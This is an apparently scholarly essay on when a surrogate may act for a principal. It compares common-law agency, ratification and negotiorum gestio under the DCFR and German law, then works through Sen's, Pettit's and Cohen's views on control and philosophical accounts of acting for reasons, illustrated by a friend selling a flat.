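
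Rasmusen explains these rules by asking who can prevent mistakes most cheaply. In his model, a principal wants to buy something that she values at V<sub>p</sub> and that costs the seller V<sub>t</sub> to produce. An agent, whose use costs c<sub>a</sub>, may order the wrong thing, which is worth X less to her. The probability f of this mistake falls as the principal and the seller spend more on care, c<sub>p</sub> and c<sub>t</sub>. The total gain from the deal is

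(V<sub>p</sub> − V<sub>t</sub>) − f(c<sub>p</sub>, c<sub>t</sub>)X − c<sub>a</sub> − (c<sub>p</sub> + c<sub>t</sub>).

Spending another pound on care is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss, fX, by more than a pound. The principal can choose and supervise her agent, and the seller can ask about the agent's instructions or confirm with her. The seller would have no reason to check if mistaken contracts always bound the principal, and she would have little reason to supervise if they never did. Rasmusen therefore favours placing the loss on whoever could have avoided it at lower cost.

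On this account, it is clearly worth phoning the owner before buying a flat, but perhaps not before buying a sack of flour. The call is worth less when the agent is nearly always right. Confirmation is valuable here only because it prevents mistakes, so the model gives no reason to regret not calling if the guess turns out to be correct.

The common law has sometimes gone further in protecting the seller. In *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1892), brewers had forbidden the manager of their beer-house to buy anything except bottled ales and mineral waters. His name was over the door, and a supplier who gave credit to him alone sold him cigars and Bovril. The court made the brewers pay, although they had done nothing to suggest that the manager was their agent.

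### Ratification

A principal can ratify an act even if her agent had no authority to do it. In an example from Rasmusen, a flour salesman promises a customer eggs, which he has no authority to sell. His employer approves the promise the next day and is then bound by it. Under the DCFR, a ratified act counts as authorized. If Tom accepted an offer for Ines without authority on Monday and she ratified his acceptance on Thursday, they would be in the same position as if he had been authorized on Monday.

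Ines does not have to ratify, however, even if she wanted the offer accepted when Tom accepted it on Monday. Suppose that on Wednesday a second buyer offers 20,000 euros more. She can still refuse to adopt Tom's contract. Her earlier wish makes it more likely that she will ratify, but it has no legal effect of its own. Her decision on Thursday, made with the contract in front of her, makes the sale hers.

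This gives her a chance to wait and see at the first buyer's expense, so there are limits on ratification:

- She can ratify only what Tom did as her purported representative. If he had signed in his own name, there would be nothing for her to adopt.
- Ratification does not affect the rights of other people. If she has already sold the flat to the second buyer, she cannot take it back from him by ratifying the earlier sale.
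- Under the DCFR, a buyer who knows that Tom had no authority can set a reasonable deadline, after which she can no longer ratify.
- In American law, she is not bound by a ratification that she made without knowing the material facts. She must also take the whole transaction or none of it, and she is too late once the buyer has withdrawn.

If Ines refuses, Tom may owe the buyer money. Under the DCFR, he must put the buyer in the position the buyer would have been in if Tom had been authorised, unless the buyer knew or should have known that Tom lacked authority. If the flat is worth 20,000 euros more than the agreed price, Tom could owe that amount, even though he correctly guessed what Ines wanted at the time.

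If Ines ratifies a sale by an agent who exceeded his mandate, she normally gives up any claim against him for doing so. She can keep the claim if she promptly tells him that she is reserving her remedies.

### Unrequested help from Rome to the German code

Roman law developed claims for cases in which the principal had neither asked for help nor approved it. Lawyers still call them *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another's affairs without a mandate. Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, traces them to the social duties that Romans owed to people close to them. A typical helper looked after an absent man's property, went to court for him or repaired his house. At first, the claims mainly protected the absent man, who could demand what the helper had received and damages for mismanagement. Later, the helper could also claim his expenses.

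The Roman jurist Africanus discussed a case close to Tom's, in a passage of Justinian's Digest that *D. 3,5,45 pr.-1* (Giovannini, 2024) analyses. A principal asks a man's son to buy her a piece of land. The father hears about this and buys the land for her himself. His claim depends on why he bought it. If he did so because he knew that she needed the land and wanted someone to buy it, their claims against each other are those of *negotiorum gestio*, exactly as if she had given no mandate to anybody. Knowing what she wants does not make him her agent. If he bought the land to save his son from being sued for failing to carry out the mandate, Africanus would let him sue on the mandate in his son's place.

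A Roman helper could recover his expenses only if his management had been useful. According to Giovannini, Proculus measured usefulness objectively, while for Celsus it depended on the particular owner. Suppose a neighbour props up a house that its owner had decided to let fall down. An objective test might favour the neighbour if the repair was sound and cost less than the house was worth, but a test that depends on the owner would count against him, since she had no use for the house.

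Modern legal systems differ in how they treat a helper who was not asked. Jansen reports that the common law has no general institution of this kind and grants similar remedies only in very specific circumstances. Austrian law starts from the principle that interfering in another person's affairs is normally unlawful. French and Scots law do not pay the helper for his work, while German law may compensate him for injuries. Under section 683 of the German Civil Code, a helper can claim his expenses as an agent could if his intervention accords with the principal's interest and with her actual or presumed will. Her presumed will is what she would have wanted if asked, and it matters when nobody can establish her actual will. Because the intervention must accord with both her interest and her will, a helper generally cannot charge her for something that benefited her but that she did not want.

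Some writers have argued that a helper should recover his expenses even if he misjudged the principal's situation, provided he was not negligent. Jansen replies that lawyers have never accepted this for *negotiorum gestio* and that it leads to highly implausible results. If he is right, correctness matters much more for helpers than for agents. Tom still has authority if he has a mandate and makes a reasonable mistake about what Ines wants, but a helper without a mandate who makes the same mistake must bear his own costs. This difference seems fair because Ines took the risk of Tom's mistakes when she asked him to use his judgment, but not when a neighbour chose to help her unasked.

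### The duty to discover what the principal wants

The DCFR puts more weight on how the helper proceeded. Article V.-1:101 applies when someone acts mainly intending to benefit another person, and either he has a reasonable ground for acting or she approves without a delay that would harm him. He has no reasonable ground if he knows or should know that she is against it, or if he had a reasonable opportunity to discover her wishes and did not take it.

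Lawyers have discussed *negotiorum gestio* in cases where someone buys a stamp for a collector who has not asked for it. Suppose a man at an auction sees a stamp that his friend has wanted for years. The lot will not come up for another hour and his phone is in his pocket, but he buys the stamp for 200 euros without asking her. Under the DCFR, he had no reasonable ground for acting, because he could have asked, even though he guessed correctly that she wanted it. If she had been on a plane and the bidding had been about to start, his failure to ask would not have counted against him.

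German law also requires a helper to tell the principal as soon as he can, and to wait for her decision unless delay would be dangerous. But section 683 does not make reimbursement of his expenses depend on whether he asked. The man with the stamp might therefore recover 200 euros under the German rule but nothing under Article V.-1:101 unless his friend approved.

Under the DCFR, a correct guess does not excuse a failure to ask. The rule may reflect a view that asking is valuable in itself, but it also has a practical justification. Helpers who could ask and do not will often be wrong, and reimbursing those who happened to guess right would encourage everyone to take the chance. Similarly, a motorist who drives through a red light breaks the law even if he hits nobody, although the purpose of the law is to prevent collisions. The article is compatible with either explanation. It shows that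 a legal system can make asking a condition of the helper's rights without first deciding whether asking is more than a way of avoiding mistakes.

A helper who meets the conditions can recover what he reasonably spent, and can claim payment for his work if he acted in the course of his profession or trade. He may also be able to claim for an injury he suffered while protecting the principal from danger. He must take reasonable care and act as he can reasonably assume she would wish. Even if his first guess was correct, he must seek her consent to further steps as far as is possible and reasonable. Afterwards he must report to her and hand over whatever he obtained.

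A helper who does not meet the conditions may still have a claim for unjustified enrichment, which concerns what the other person has gained without a legal basis. Värv (2008), in *The Draft Common Frame of Reference's Regulation of Unjustified Enrichment*, compares the two kinds of claim using an Estonian case. In 1999 a couple began to build an annex to the house of one partner's aunt, with her consent. The aunt's relative died in 2003, and the next year she refused to let the surviving partner in. The survivor sued her for the building costs. Värv doubts whether the couple had acted predominantly for the aunt's benefit, as the Draft Common Frame of Reference requires, since they were building a home for themselves. Under Estonian law, even a partial wish to benefit her would be enough.

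If the claim is for enrichment, the survivor can recover no more than C has gained, and an Estonian court would consider how useful the annex is to her and what she intended to do with the house. Värv points out that the principal's approval can leave a helper with less. Approval brings the case under the rules on benevolent help. Under those rules, a helper who is not a professional cannot charge for his work, and one who did not intend to claim his expenses when he incurred them may lose his right to them. An enrichment claim could include the value of the work, because the owner has saved the cost of hiring builders. But approval gives the survivor more time to sue under Estonian law, ten years from when the claim falls due instead of three years from learning of it.

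Jansen criticizes the European rules for taking rescue as their model and for making the principal's protection depend on whether the helper was justified. Jansen argues that the principal needs a right to an account and to any profits at least as much when someone has interfered selfishly as when a friend has tried to help. This objection seems right, but it is not an argument against a duty to ask. A code could make only the helper's claims depend on whether he asked, and let the principal hold him to account either way.

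### Reimbursement and the power to bind

A right to reimbursement does not include a power to make contracts for someone. If a neighbour pays a plumber to stop a leak in Ines's flat, he may be able to recover the bill from her, but that does not mean he could have signed the plumber's contract in her name, so that she owed the plumber directly. Section 683 gives a German helper only the claim for expenses. Jansen notes that some legal systems in the French tradition have also recognized a power of representation since the nineteenth century, and that the common law has long given a comparable power to ships' captains. Such a power lets the plumber claim directly from Ines, instead of claiming from the neighbour, who would then have to claim from her.

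Under Article V.-3:106 of the DCFR, a helper who satisfies the conditions for benevolent intervention may make contracts as the principal's representative, insofar as they can reasonably be expected to benefit her. This comes close to letting a friend act in a competent adult's place because he knows what she would want, but knowing her wishes is not enough. The law grants the power only if he has a reasonable ground for acting, the contract can reasonably be expected to benefit her, and he had no reasonable chance to ask her.

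### The flat sale in both bodies of law

The two bodies of law treat the four versions of the sale as follows:

| Case | Does the contract bind Ines at common law? | Tom's position under the DCFR |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | Yes, if her request reasonably covers accepting offers | He may act on the wishes she could be expected to have |
| No mandate | No, unless she ratifies | He may recover his expenses, and perhaps bind her, if he had a reasonable ground |
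| Reachable | Yes, on the same condition as in the base case | He should have asked if the offer called for a decision by her |
| Survey only | Yes, on the same condition as in the base case | He may act on her likely wishes, but has weak evidence of them |

The common-law results also depend on Ines having authorized Tom in the right form. If the law requires a signed document before an agent can sell land, a sale Tom makes on her oral request will not normally bind her, although she may lose the right to object if she led the buyer to rely on Tom's authority.

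In the base case, Tom is in a good position under both sets of rules. If accepting offers is part of handling the sale, as accepting bids is part of running an auction, he has actual authority. The DCFR also lets him rely on what Ines probably wants, since the offer expires tonight and he cannot reach her. If accepting offers falls just outside his mandate, he may still be protected against a complaint from her, but the buyer will probably need her ratification.

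The survey could matter to Tom's authority only if Ines's request is unclear. Even then, it is unlikely to settle what she meant, because other owners' answers are not manifestations by Ines. At most, they might show what someone in her position usually means when she asks a friend to handle a sale. Under the DCFR, Tom could count the survey as part of the information he gathered, but he would have to explain why he expected her to agree with the 80% rather than the rest.

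When Ines can be reached, Tom's failure to phone her does not cancel a mandate that clearly covers the offer. It matters more if the mandate is unclear, because a reasonable agent who was unsure what his principal meant would ring her if he could. Under the DCFR, Tom may also have broken his duty to ask for a direction. The buyer would still have his contract if Tom acted within his authority, and Ines would have trouble showing any loss, since she got the sale she wanted. The correct guess therefore protects Tom from paying damages, but it does not show that he was right not to call.

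The two bodies of law differ most when Tom has no mandate. At common law, he has no actual authority, and he has no apparent authority unless Ines has led the buyer to think otherwise. Under the DCFR, he could argue that he acted to benefit her, had no way to ask her, and had good evidence that she would agree. If a court accepted this as a reasonable ground, he could claim his expenses and might have had the power to bind her. But the argument is weak for the sale of a home, because the flat would have come to no harm overnight and Ines would only have missed an offer. Jansen observes that if *negotiorum gestio* is treated as emergency help, nobody has to tolerate interference that is merely useful. A court that took this view would leave the flat unsold unless Ines chose to ratify the sale.

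## Whether the outcome depends on what the principal wants

Courts ask what Ines said or did, because other people have to rely on it. Some philosophers hold that a person can control an outcome without saying or doing anything about it, if what she wants determines what happens. Tom accepted the offer and Ines wanted it accepted, but on this view she controlled the outcome only if he would have turned the offer down had she wanted to keep the flat.

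### Direct and indirect liberty

The view goes back to the economist Amartya Sen. In 1970 he proved that no rule for combining people's preferences into a social ranking can guarantee a consistent ranking if it has to work for whatever preferences people have, respect any preference they all share, and make at least two people decisive about something in their own private sphere. Other writers then argued about what "decisive" should mean, and the philosopher Philip Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) describes two readings. On the narrower one, a person is decisive between A and B only if she can choose between them. On the broader one, she is also decisive if she has no chance to choose but gets whatever she would have chosen. Sen's theorem holds on both readings, but Sen prefers the broader one and calls the liberty it adds indirect.

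One of Sen's examples is an unconscious patient. Her doctors know that she does not want a certain treatment, so they withhold it, although they think it would improve her chances of recovery. She makes no choice, but in his view the doctors serve her liberty by doing what she would have chosen. Someone who looked only at who made the decision would miss this.

Suppose the doctors give the patient the treatment because they reason that she would accept it if she had been to medical school. They are then following a person she might have become, which gives the actual patient no power over what happens. Pettit therefore assumes that what she "would have chosen" has to express a disposition she has now, which he calls a "preference". This differs slightly from a ranking in her mind, but Ines has both, since she ranks selling first and would say yes if Tom asked her.

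A disposition like this can also vary with the circumstances. Ines wants to sell tonight, but perhaps she would rather keep the flat if her sister needed somewhere to live. Her preference decides the outcome only if Tom would sell as things stand but refuse if her sister needed the flat. If he has noticed that she wants to sell but doesn't know what her wish depends on, he could be right tonight and still make the wrong choice if her sister rang to say she needed a home.

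### Getting what one wants because one wants it

Pettit argues that people control an outcome only if it comes about because they prefer it. An outcome can regularly suit them without being under their control. For example, a man who likes rain and lives in a wet town gets the weather he likes on most days, but he does not control the weather.

This condition concerns what guides the surrogate, and he can meet it with almost any motive. He may listen to what the principal says from day to day, or follow instructions she left earlier. He may even rely on his own guesses, if she would dismiss him for guessing badly. For example, a chauffeur may never have asked his employer which route she likes, but know that she will replace him if he keeps choosing the wrong one. Even if he dislikes her and cares only about his wages, her preference still controls which route he takes.

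Pettit's next condition, which he calls content-independence, is that the preference must prevail whatever it is. If Tom would sell Ines's flat whether or not she wanted to sell, she does not control whether he sells it. Pettit argues, following Isaiah Berlin, that without this condition people could free themselves by changing what they want. A prisoner who came to prefer life in prison would get what he preferred, but he would not be free, because the door would stay locked if he changed his mind. Similarly, if Tom accepts every offer that arrives, Ines cannot gain control over the sale by talking herself into wanting it.

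Standard economic analysis leaves out this kind of loss. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, notes that economists usually value a shopper's options by the one she picks, so they would regard her as equally well off if every other option disappeared. Sen replies that how much freedom she has is separate from how much that freedom contributes to her well-being. Ines could accept both points. She is no worse off tonight for having a friend who would have sold her flat whatever she wanted, but she has less control than she may have thought.

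### How often the surrogate is right, and how much the owner's wish matters

An example with numbers makes it easier to see the difference between being right and being under someone's control. Suppose 1,000 owners each have an offer that expires tonight, and 800 of them want to accept. Either of two surrogates, Petra or Marek, might handle these sales. Petra has seen a survey showing that 80% of owners would accept, so she always accepts. Marek ignores the survey and reads each owner's past choices. He correctly judges 75% of the willing owners and 75% of the unwilling ones.

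| | Petra follows the survey | Marek reads each owner's record |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting for a willing owner | 1 | 0.75 |
| Chance of accepting for an unwilling owner | 1 | 0.25 |
| Owners out of 1,000 who get what they want | 800 | 750 |
| Unwilling owners whose flats the surrogate sells | 200 | 50 |
| Willing owners who miss the offer | 0 | 200 |

Let p be the share of owners who want to accept, a the chance that the surrogate accepts for a willing owner, and b the chance that the surrogate accepts for an unwilling one. Then

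accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

and the difference that an owner's preference makes to the chance of a sale is

a − b.

Petra's accuracy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and Marek's is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75. But the owner's preference changes the probability that Petra sells by 1 − 1 = 0, and the probability that Marek sells by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Petra is right more often, although the owners' wishes have no influence on what she does. If 99% of owners wanted to sell, she would be right 99% of the time, and their wishes would still have no influence.

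The owner has control only if a − b is positive. An enemy who found out what each owner wanted and did the opposite would score −1. Everything he did would depend on what the owners wanted, and they would all be worse off for it.

Trying to be right as often as possible can even remove the owner's influence on the outcome. Suppose Petra also gets Marek's readings of the records. He reads 350 of them as pointing to a refusal, but 150 of these belong to unwilling owners and 200 to willing owners whose records he has misread. So even when he reads a record as pointing to a refusal, there is a 57% chance that the owner wants to accept. If Petra only wants to maximize her number of correct guesses, she should accept every offer, whatever Marek's readings are.

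She should probably also consider how bad each kind of mistake is. Selling someone's home against her will seems worse than making her miss one offer. Compared with Petra, Marek spares 150 owners an unwanted sale and makes 200 others miss an offer they wanted, so he does less harm overall if an unwanted sale is more than a third worse than a missed offer. This reason to prefer Marek does not depend on control having any value of its own. Anyone who would still choose him if the two mistakes were equally bad must think it matters that an owner's wishes affect what happens to her flat, even though fewer owners would get what they want. Ines might not agree, because as a willing owner she is certain to get her sale from Petra and has a one in four chance of missing it with Marek.

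Marek does not give her full control either. Pettit allows that an arrangement may only make it probable that a person gets what she prefers, and he leaves it to judgment how much dependence on other things is too much. But Marek's figures describe owners as a group. If Ines changed her mind this morning, her record would stay the same and Marek would do the same thing. Her long-standing attitudes have some influence on him, but a new wish has none. If he phoned each owner and did as she asked, a would be 1 and b would be 0, so he would always be right and the owner's preference would determine what he did. A more accurate survey could not make his action depend on her current preference in this way.

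### Depending on someone's favour

Pettit adds a third condition, which he does not find explicitly in Sen. A person's preference must be decisive without depending on the goodwill of people who could withdraw it whenever they liked. Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his fortune on his poorest subjects. The ruler hires excellent teachers, provides plenty of food and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. Nobody has to use any of this, so the subjects' preferences prevail whatever they are, but only for as long as the ruler feels generous.

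Pettit defends this condition as he defends content-independence. Without it, people on bad terms with their masters could free themselves by learning to flatter them. In a variation on his example, the subjects can keep the schools and hospitals running by fawning on the ruler and his family. This might be sensible, but Pettit thinks most people would find it repellent, and that the subjects would lose their standing as persons.

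This makes it much harder for a friend's help to count as control. Suppose Tom has no mandate but always tries to find out what Ines wants and does it. He has sold things for her when she wanted to sell them and left them alone when she did not. Her preference guides him, whatever it is. But she cannot make him carry on. If they quarrelled, he could start ignoring her wishes, so her preference is not decisive in Pettit's sense. Ines is in a better position in the base case, because she can withdraw Tom's mandate and he has a legal duty to follow her instructions.

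Sen does not accept Pettit's condition. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, describes Sen's example of a disabled woman who can leave her house whenever she wants because kind volunteers always help her, and another woman who can do so because her servants must obey her. Sen says that both have the capability to go out, meaning a real opportunity to do so. Begon sides with Pettit, at least about what governments should aim for, because the volunteers may lose interest and a woman who has to keep them friendly does not have the respect that a citizen is owed. Some contemporary theorists of freedom, such as Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter, would also reject the condition. As Moen describes their view, people are free to do something as long as nobody prevents them, so someone's unchecked power to interfere does not by itself make them unfree.

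Both sides seem partly right, because they are describing different things. Tom's freedom to ignore Ines's wish should not affect whether it governed what he did tonight. A volunteer who pushes a wheelchair to the park because its user wants to go there is following her wish as closely as a servant would. But Tom's freedom to stop matters a great deal to whether Ines can count on such treatment. Pettit's condition is therefore more relevant to how secure her control is than to whether she had any on this occasion.

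### Control by someone who could step in

People often do nothing because they like how things are going. Suppose two women buy coffee in the same café every morning. One asks for oat milk, so the owner keeps it in stock. The other likes it too, but says nothing because it is always there. If the first woman moved away and the oat milk ran out, the second would ask for it and the owner would order more. The second woman therefore has some control over what the café stocks, although she has never done anything about it.

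Pettit calls this virtual control. A person has it when she goes along with an arrangement only because it gives her what she prefers, and would get it changed if it stopped doing so. The people who serve her may be following someone else's wishes, as the café owner is. Pettit's *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009) treats whether control is active or virtual as independent of whether it is direct or indirect. Sen's unconscious patient has indirect control if her wishes guide the doctors, but she cannot have virtual control, because she could not step in if they began to ignore her.

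Virtual control can give an owner influence over a surrogate whose evidence is poor. Suppose Ines knows that Petra accepts every fair offer, and Ines can take her flat off the list at any time by sending a message. She leaves it there because she wants to sell. If she changed her mind, she would message Petra, who would then refuse the offer. Petra knows no more about Ines than before, but the chance of an unwanted sale has fallen from 1 to almost 0. So the figures in the table apply only to owners who cannot opt out.

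Pettit says that a person may go along with such an arrangement "with or without their knowledge", where "their" refers to the people serving her. It is less clear what happens when the principal herself does not know that anyone is serving her, since she presumably has to know about something to let it continue because it suits her.

However, she doesn't need to know much about it. Suppose Ines lets the flat through an agency, where a clerk she has never heard of chooses the repairs he thinks she would want. She reads the agency's monthly statement and is happy with it. If he started ordering things she disliked, she would complain and the agency would stop him. Even if she thinks a computer chooses the repairs, Ines has virtual control over them because she sees the results and the agency answers to her.

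Suppose that she never reads the statements. Perhaps she would still object if she knew of a repair she disliked. But people would object to most of the unpleasant things others do behind their backs, and that gives them no control over those things. For control, a principal who does not know she is being served therefore needs at least a way to notice when the results no longer suit her, and someone who will respond when she complains. She also needs enough time. Virtual control works best for things that happen repeatedly, like repairs or milk deliveries. A sale happens once, and if Tom has the authority to make it, Ines will hear about it only when it is too late to stop him.

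In the no-mandate case, Ines can refuse to ratify the contract when she comes home, so she has the final say over whether it binds her. But her wishes determine what Tom writes to the buyer tonight only if he chooses to follow them.

### Cohen's two objections

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made two objections to Sen that seem at first to conflict. One is that Sen calls people free when they have merely got what they wanted. In *Amartya Sen's Unequal World*, a review of one of Sen's books, Cohen (1994) distinguishes two values in the successful exercise of freedom: the world conforms to a person's will, and she is the one who makes it conform. As Begon reports, he thinks the second sometimes matters little, and that people can welcome a world that happens to suit them. But he denies that they are free just because it suits them.

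Cohen's other objection is that Sen overvalues activity. Sen proposes to judge how well a society is doing by its members' capabilities, and Cohen complained in 1993 that this gives an "athletic" picture of a good life, in which benefits count only if people achieve them for themselves. Babies get nourishment from food without exercising any capability. An adult can be nourished through a drip, and can stay healthy because somebody else has got rid of the local mosquitoes. Cohen thinks Sen's theory has no proper place for these benefits. Olsaretti (2005) combines the two objections into a dilemma in which either Sen's idea of freedom is too broad or his idea of well-being is implausibly active.

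Pettit answers the second objection by saying that Cohen confuses preference with choice. Sen wants people's preferences to be decisive, and they can be decisive even while people lie in bed. On the first objection, Pettit argues that one can keep to the distinction between control and luck by requiring that people get what they prefer because they prefer it. He does not try to show that Sen always kept to the distinction.

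Sen's example of the police is the hard case for this reply. Sen does not want to be mugged, and he says that police who prevent street crime serve his liberty, although they are in control. Cohen could say that Sen merely gets what he wants. Pettit replies that the police act on this preference because nearly all citizens share it, and that the public would force them to change if they stopped. Since Sen wants what the others want, the police could not ignore his preference without ignoring theirs.

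This shows that citizens together control the police, but it is less clear how much control Sen has. If he alone had wanted something different, the police would have carried on as before, and he would not have got what he wanted. He is like an owner whose flat Petra sells. If most owners stopped wanting to sell, the next survey would show this and Petra would change her policy, but she ignores what any single owner wants. Pettit seems to recognize the problem, since he describes the freedom such institutions give people as modest and collective.

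For some goods, each person can have only a share in collective control. Begon discusses a plan to rid a region of malaria. No single resident can have the power to decide whether this happens, because that would take the decision away from her neighbours. Begon concludes that the affected group should decide together, and that a government should not impose even a beneficial plan without consulting them. But Tom can sell Ines's flat without selling anyone else's, so there is no similar justification for letting the majority's preference decide what happens to hers.

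Other defenders of Sen have given up one side of Cohen's dilemma. Olsaretti argues that well-being requires people to endorse what they do and are, and that they are more likely to endorse it if they were free to do otherwise. As Begon presents this view, you endorse something as long as nobody has forced it on you, which may hold even when you accept it because someone has hypnotized or indoctrinated you. Begon takes the other side and agrees with Cohen that freedom requires control. But Begon reads the capability approach as a theory of what governments owe people, which need not imply that passive benefits do them no good. A government can have reason to give people control over their health even if a drip would nourish them just as well as a meal.

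Begon also adds a condition that Pettit's original account lacks. A person must form the preference appropriately, without coercion and with knowledge of the relevant facts. This matters for surrogates, who can often influence what the principal wants. Suppose Tom would like Ines to sell, so he tells her falsely that prices are about to collapse. She comes to want a quick sale, and he then does whatever she wants. The sale depends on her preference, but he has determined what she prefers, so it would be odd to say that she was in control.

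### Control and agency

Even when a person's preference settles the outcome, she may not have brought it about. A burglar might, for example, take only what people want to be rid of. He studies a household and learns that the owner hates a lamp her aunt gave her, so he takes it. He would have left it if she had been fond of it, and he is not free to change his ways, because his partner would report him if he took anything an owner wanted to keep. Her preference therefore determines whether the lamp stays or goes, but she has not thrown it out and could truthfully tell her aunt so.

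Begon quotes a later work in which Pettit describes a decisive preference as coming at the start of the causal sequence that determines the outcome. That may be a good account of control, but agency seems to require more. A toddler who spits out everything except pasta may determine what her family eats for months without planning any of the meals. For agency, the preference has to lead to the outcome through something the person does or decides, or through someone she has authorized to act for her.

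People can also act through others without this kind of control. If Tom's mandate covers accepting offers, Ines sells her flat through him even if he relies only on the survey and would do the same whatever she wanted tonight.

The difference matters to people because they sometimes want to make a decision themselves, as well as get the result they prefer. Suppose a couple have not yet named their baby. The father's brother knows them so well that he can tell which name they will settle on, and he registers it while they are still in hospital. If they had been going to prefer a different name, he would have registered that one instead. The parents would probably be furious, even if he proved how closely he had followed their preferences. Most people would mind much less if someone correctly guessed which brand of nappies they wanted and bought it. This supports Cohen's remark that it only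 sometimes matters who achieves the result, and suggests that whether it matters depends on the kind of decision.

The principal's knowledge also matters for blame. Suppose a woman hates her neighbour's shed, and an admirer who always does what she wants burns it down. If she knew nothing of his habit, she is not an arsonist, even though he guessed her wish correctly. Suppose instead that she has watched him carry out her unspoken wishes for years and could easily have told him to stop. She now looks at least partly responsible for the fire, because she knowingly let him go on. Virtual control is closer to agency than Sen's indirect liberty is, for the same reason. It requires the principal to go along with the arrangement, which she can do only if she has some idea that it exists. When Tom has no mandate and Ines does not know that he is answering her buyers, she has not gone along with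 the arrangement.

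## Whether a lucky guess is enough, and what statistics can show about one person

Pettit's conditions concern what Tom would have done if Ines had wanted something else. They leave open how he has to find out what she does want. If he accepts the offer on a hunch and is right, his belief about her is true, but most people would say he got lucky. Some philosophers think this matters for more than how much credit he deserves. They argue that a person acts for the reason that something is so only if he knows it is so. If they are right, a surrogate who merely guesses may do what the principal wants, but not because she wants it.

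### Acting because something is so

Hornsby (2007), in *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons*, starts from two ordinary ways of giving someone's reason for acting. Sometimes people cite a fact that favours the action, as when a man walks on the common because his dog needs a walk. Other times they cite what the person believes, which may be false. Sam is going to Beech Street because he believes he will meet Ann in a café there, but she has given him the wrong street. His belief gives him a reason to go, although there is actually no reason for him to be there.

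One might expect that a person does something because p, where p is some fact, whenever

- he does it because he believes that p, and
- the fact that p is a reason for him to do it.

Hornsby argues that this is not enough. In her example, a normally reliable friend tells a skater named Edmund that the ice in the middle of the pond is thin, so Edmund keeps to the edge. The friend has no view about the ice and only wants to keep him away from the middle, but the ice there happens to be thin. Edmund meets both conditions, but it seems wrong to say that he keeps to the edge because the ice is thin, since he would have done the same on thick ice. Hornsby concludes that Edmund lacks knowledge, and that a person acts for the reason that p only if he knows that p.

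The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a betting example that Hyman uses to defend the same condition. Someone bets heavily on a horse called Pegasus because of a hunch that it will win the Grand National. Even if Pegasus wins, the fact that it would win did not guide the bet. Even a justified belief can be true only by luck, as when someone glances at a stopped clock at the one moment when it shows the right time.

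### The forged letter

Tom could be in Edmund's position. Suppose he has a mandate to handle the sale but knows nothing about Ines's earlier choices. While looking for the keys to her flat, he finds an old letter, signed in her name, which says she would accept an offer like tonight's. Her cousin forged it, hoping to earn a commission, and had no idea what she wanted. The forgery would fool anyone who knows her handwriting. Tom accepts the offer, which is what Ines wants.

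Tom's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but Ines's wish does not explain why he holds it. If she had wanted to keep the flat, the letter would have been the same and he would still have accepted the offer. The sale is still hers, because his mandate covers it regardless of his evidence. He may even have acted on her behalf in Roughley's sense, since he adopted what he believed to be her goal. But if Hornsby is right, he accepted the offer because he believed that Ines wanted to sell, not because she wanted to.

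If Ines had written the letter herself, everything would have looked the same to Tom, and he would have been just as careful. But he would then have accepted because of what she herself said she wanted. The two cases differ in who wrote the letter, which Tom had no way to check. The knowledge condition is therefore a poor test of whether to blame a surrogate. It is more useful for deciding whether the principal's wish influenced what the surrogate did.

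### Whether belief is enough

Dancy (2011), in *Acting in Ignorance*, rejects the knowledge condition and holds that one can act for the reason that p even if p is false. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. If asked for his reason, he would talk about what she had done, not about his own state of mind. On Dancy's view, his reason is that she was unfaithful, even though she wasn't. Unger thinks it is inconsistent to say that a man's reason was that the store was going to close and then add that the store wasn't going to close.

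Hyman's reply to Dancy, *Acting for reasons* (2011), distinguishes two ideas of a reason: a premise from which someone's deliberation proceeds, which need not be true, and a fact that guides him, which he must know. This seems to remove much of the disagreement about Tom. "Ines wants to sell" was a premise of his reasoning, which is what matters to whether he was trying to serve her. But the fact that she wanted to sell did not guide him, because he did not know it.

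Other arguments for requiring knowledge concern how people judge one another's conduct. *Knowledge and Action* (2008) defends the rule that one should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if one knows it. Suppose a master chef tells his assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. If the assistant takes it out without knowing whether it is done, he looks incompetent, even if the cake turns out to be perfect. Tom would look incompetent too if Ines had told him to accept any offer she would want to accept and he accepted one on a hunch. If the hunch were correct, he would have stayed within his mandate, but she could still complain about how he had carried it out.

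Many epistemologists would answer that the assistant only needed a justified belief. The example does not refute them, because he had no good grounds for his guess. A better test is a case where someone has good grounds but lacks knowledge, like Tom with the forged letter. Few people would criticize Tom. A defender of *Knowledge and Action* can reply that he broke the rule but has an excuse, because nobody could expect him to realize that he did not know. The paper also describes a woman who remarries five years after her husband goes missing in a war, because she reasonably assumes he is dead. He comes home and complains that she should not have remarried without knowing. His complaint has some force, but her belief was false, so the case does not show that a justified belief is not enough when it is true.

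A surrogate also often has to act before he can know what the other person wants. If Tom waits until he is certain, the offer will expire, which Ines may not want. The rule can allow for this, because he may know that she *probably* wants to sell and treat that as his reason. Cunningham's *Knowledgeably Responding to Reasons* gives the example of a traveller who sees dark clouds near the airport and wonders whether his flight will be late. He knows that a storm is likely, and that is his reason for wondering. Similarly, Tom could defend accepting the offer by saying that Ines probably wanted to sell, as long as he did not claim to know more than that.

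### Knowledge or an explanatory link

Dustin Locke argues in *Knowledge, Explanation, and Motivating Reasons* that the skater lacks something other than knowledge. Locke requires an appropriate explanatory connection between the fact and what the person does. The thin ice did not explain why Edmund's friend said it was thin, so it did not explain why Edmund kept to the edge.

To separate this from knowledge, Locke imagines that aliens disguised as Edmund's mother have invaded his house. Any of them would have told him the ice was safe. By chance he asks his real mother, who inspected the ice that morning, and she tells him it is too thin. Many philosophers would say he does not know this, since he could so easily have asked an alien. But Locke thinks Edmund stays off the ice because it is thin.

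One can change the letter case in the same way. Suppose the drawer holds ten letters, nine of them forgeries that tell Tom to refuse, and he happens to pull out the one Ines wrote. On Locke's view, he can accept the offer because she wants to sell, even though he found her letter by luck. If luck of this kind rules out knowledge, Hornsby has to deny that he can accept it for that reason.

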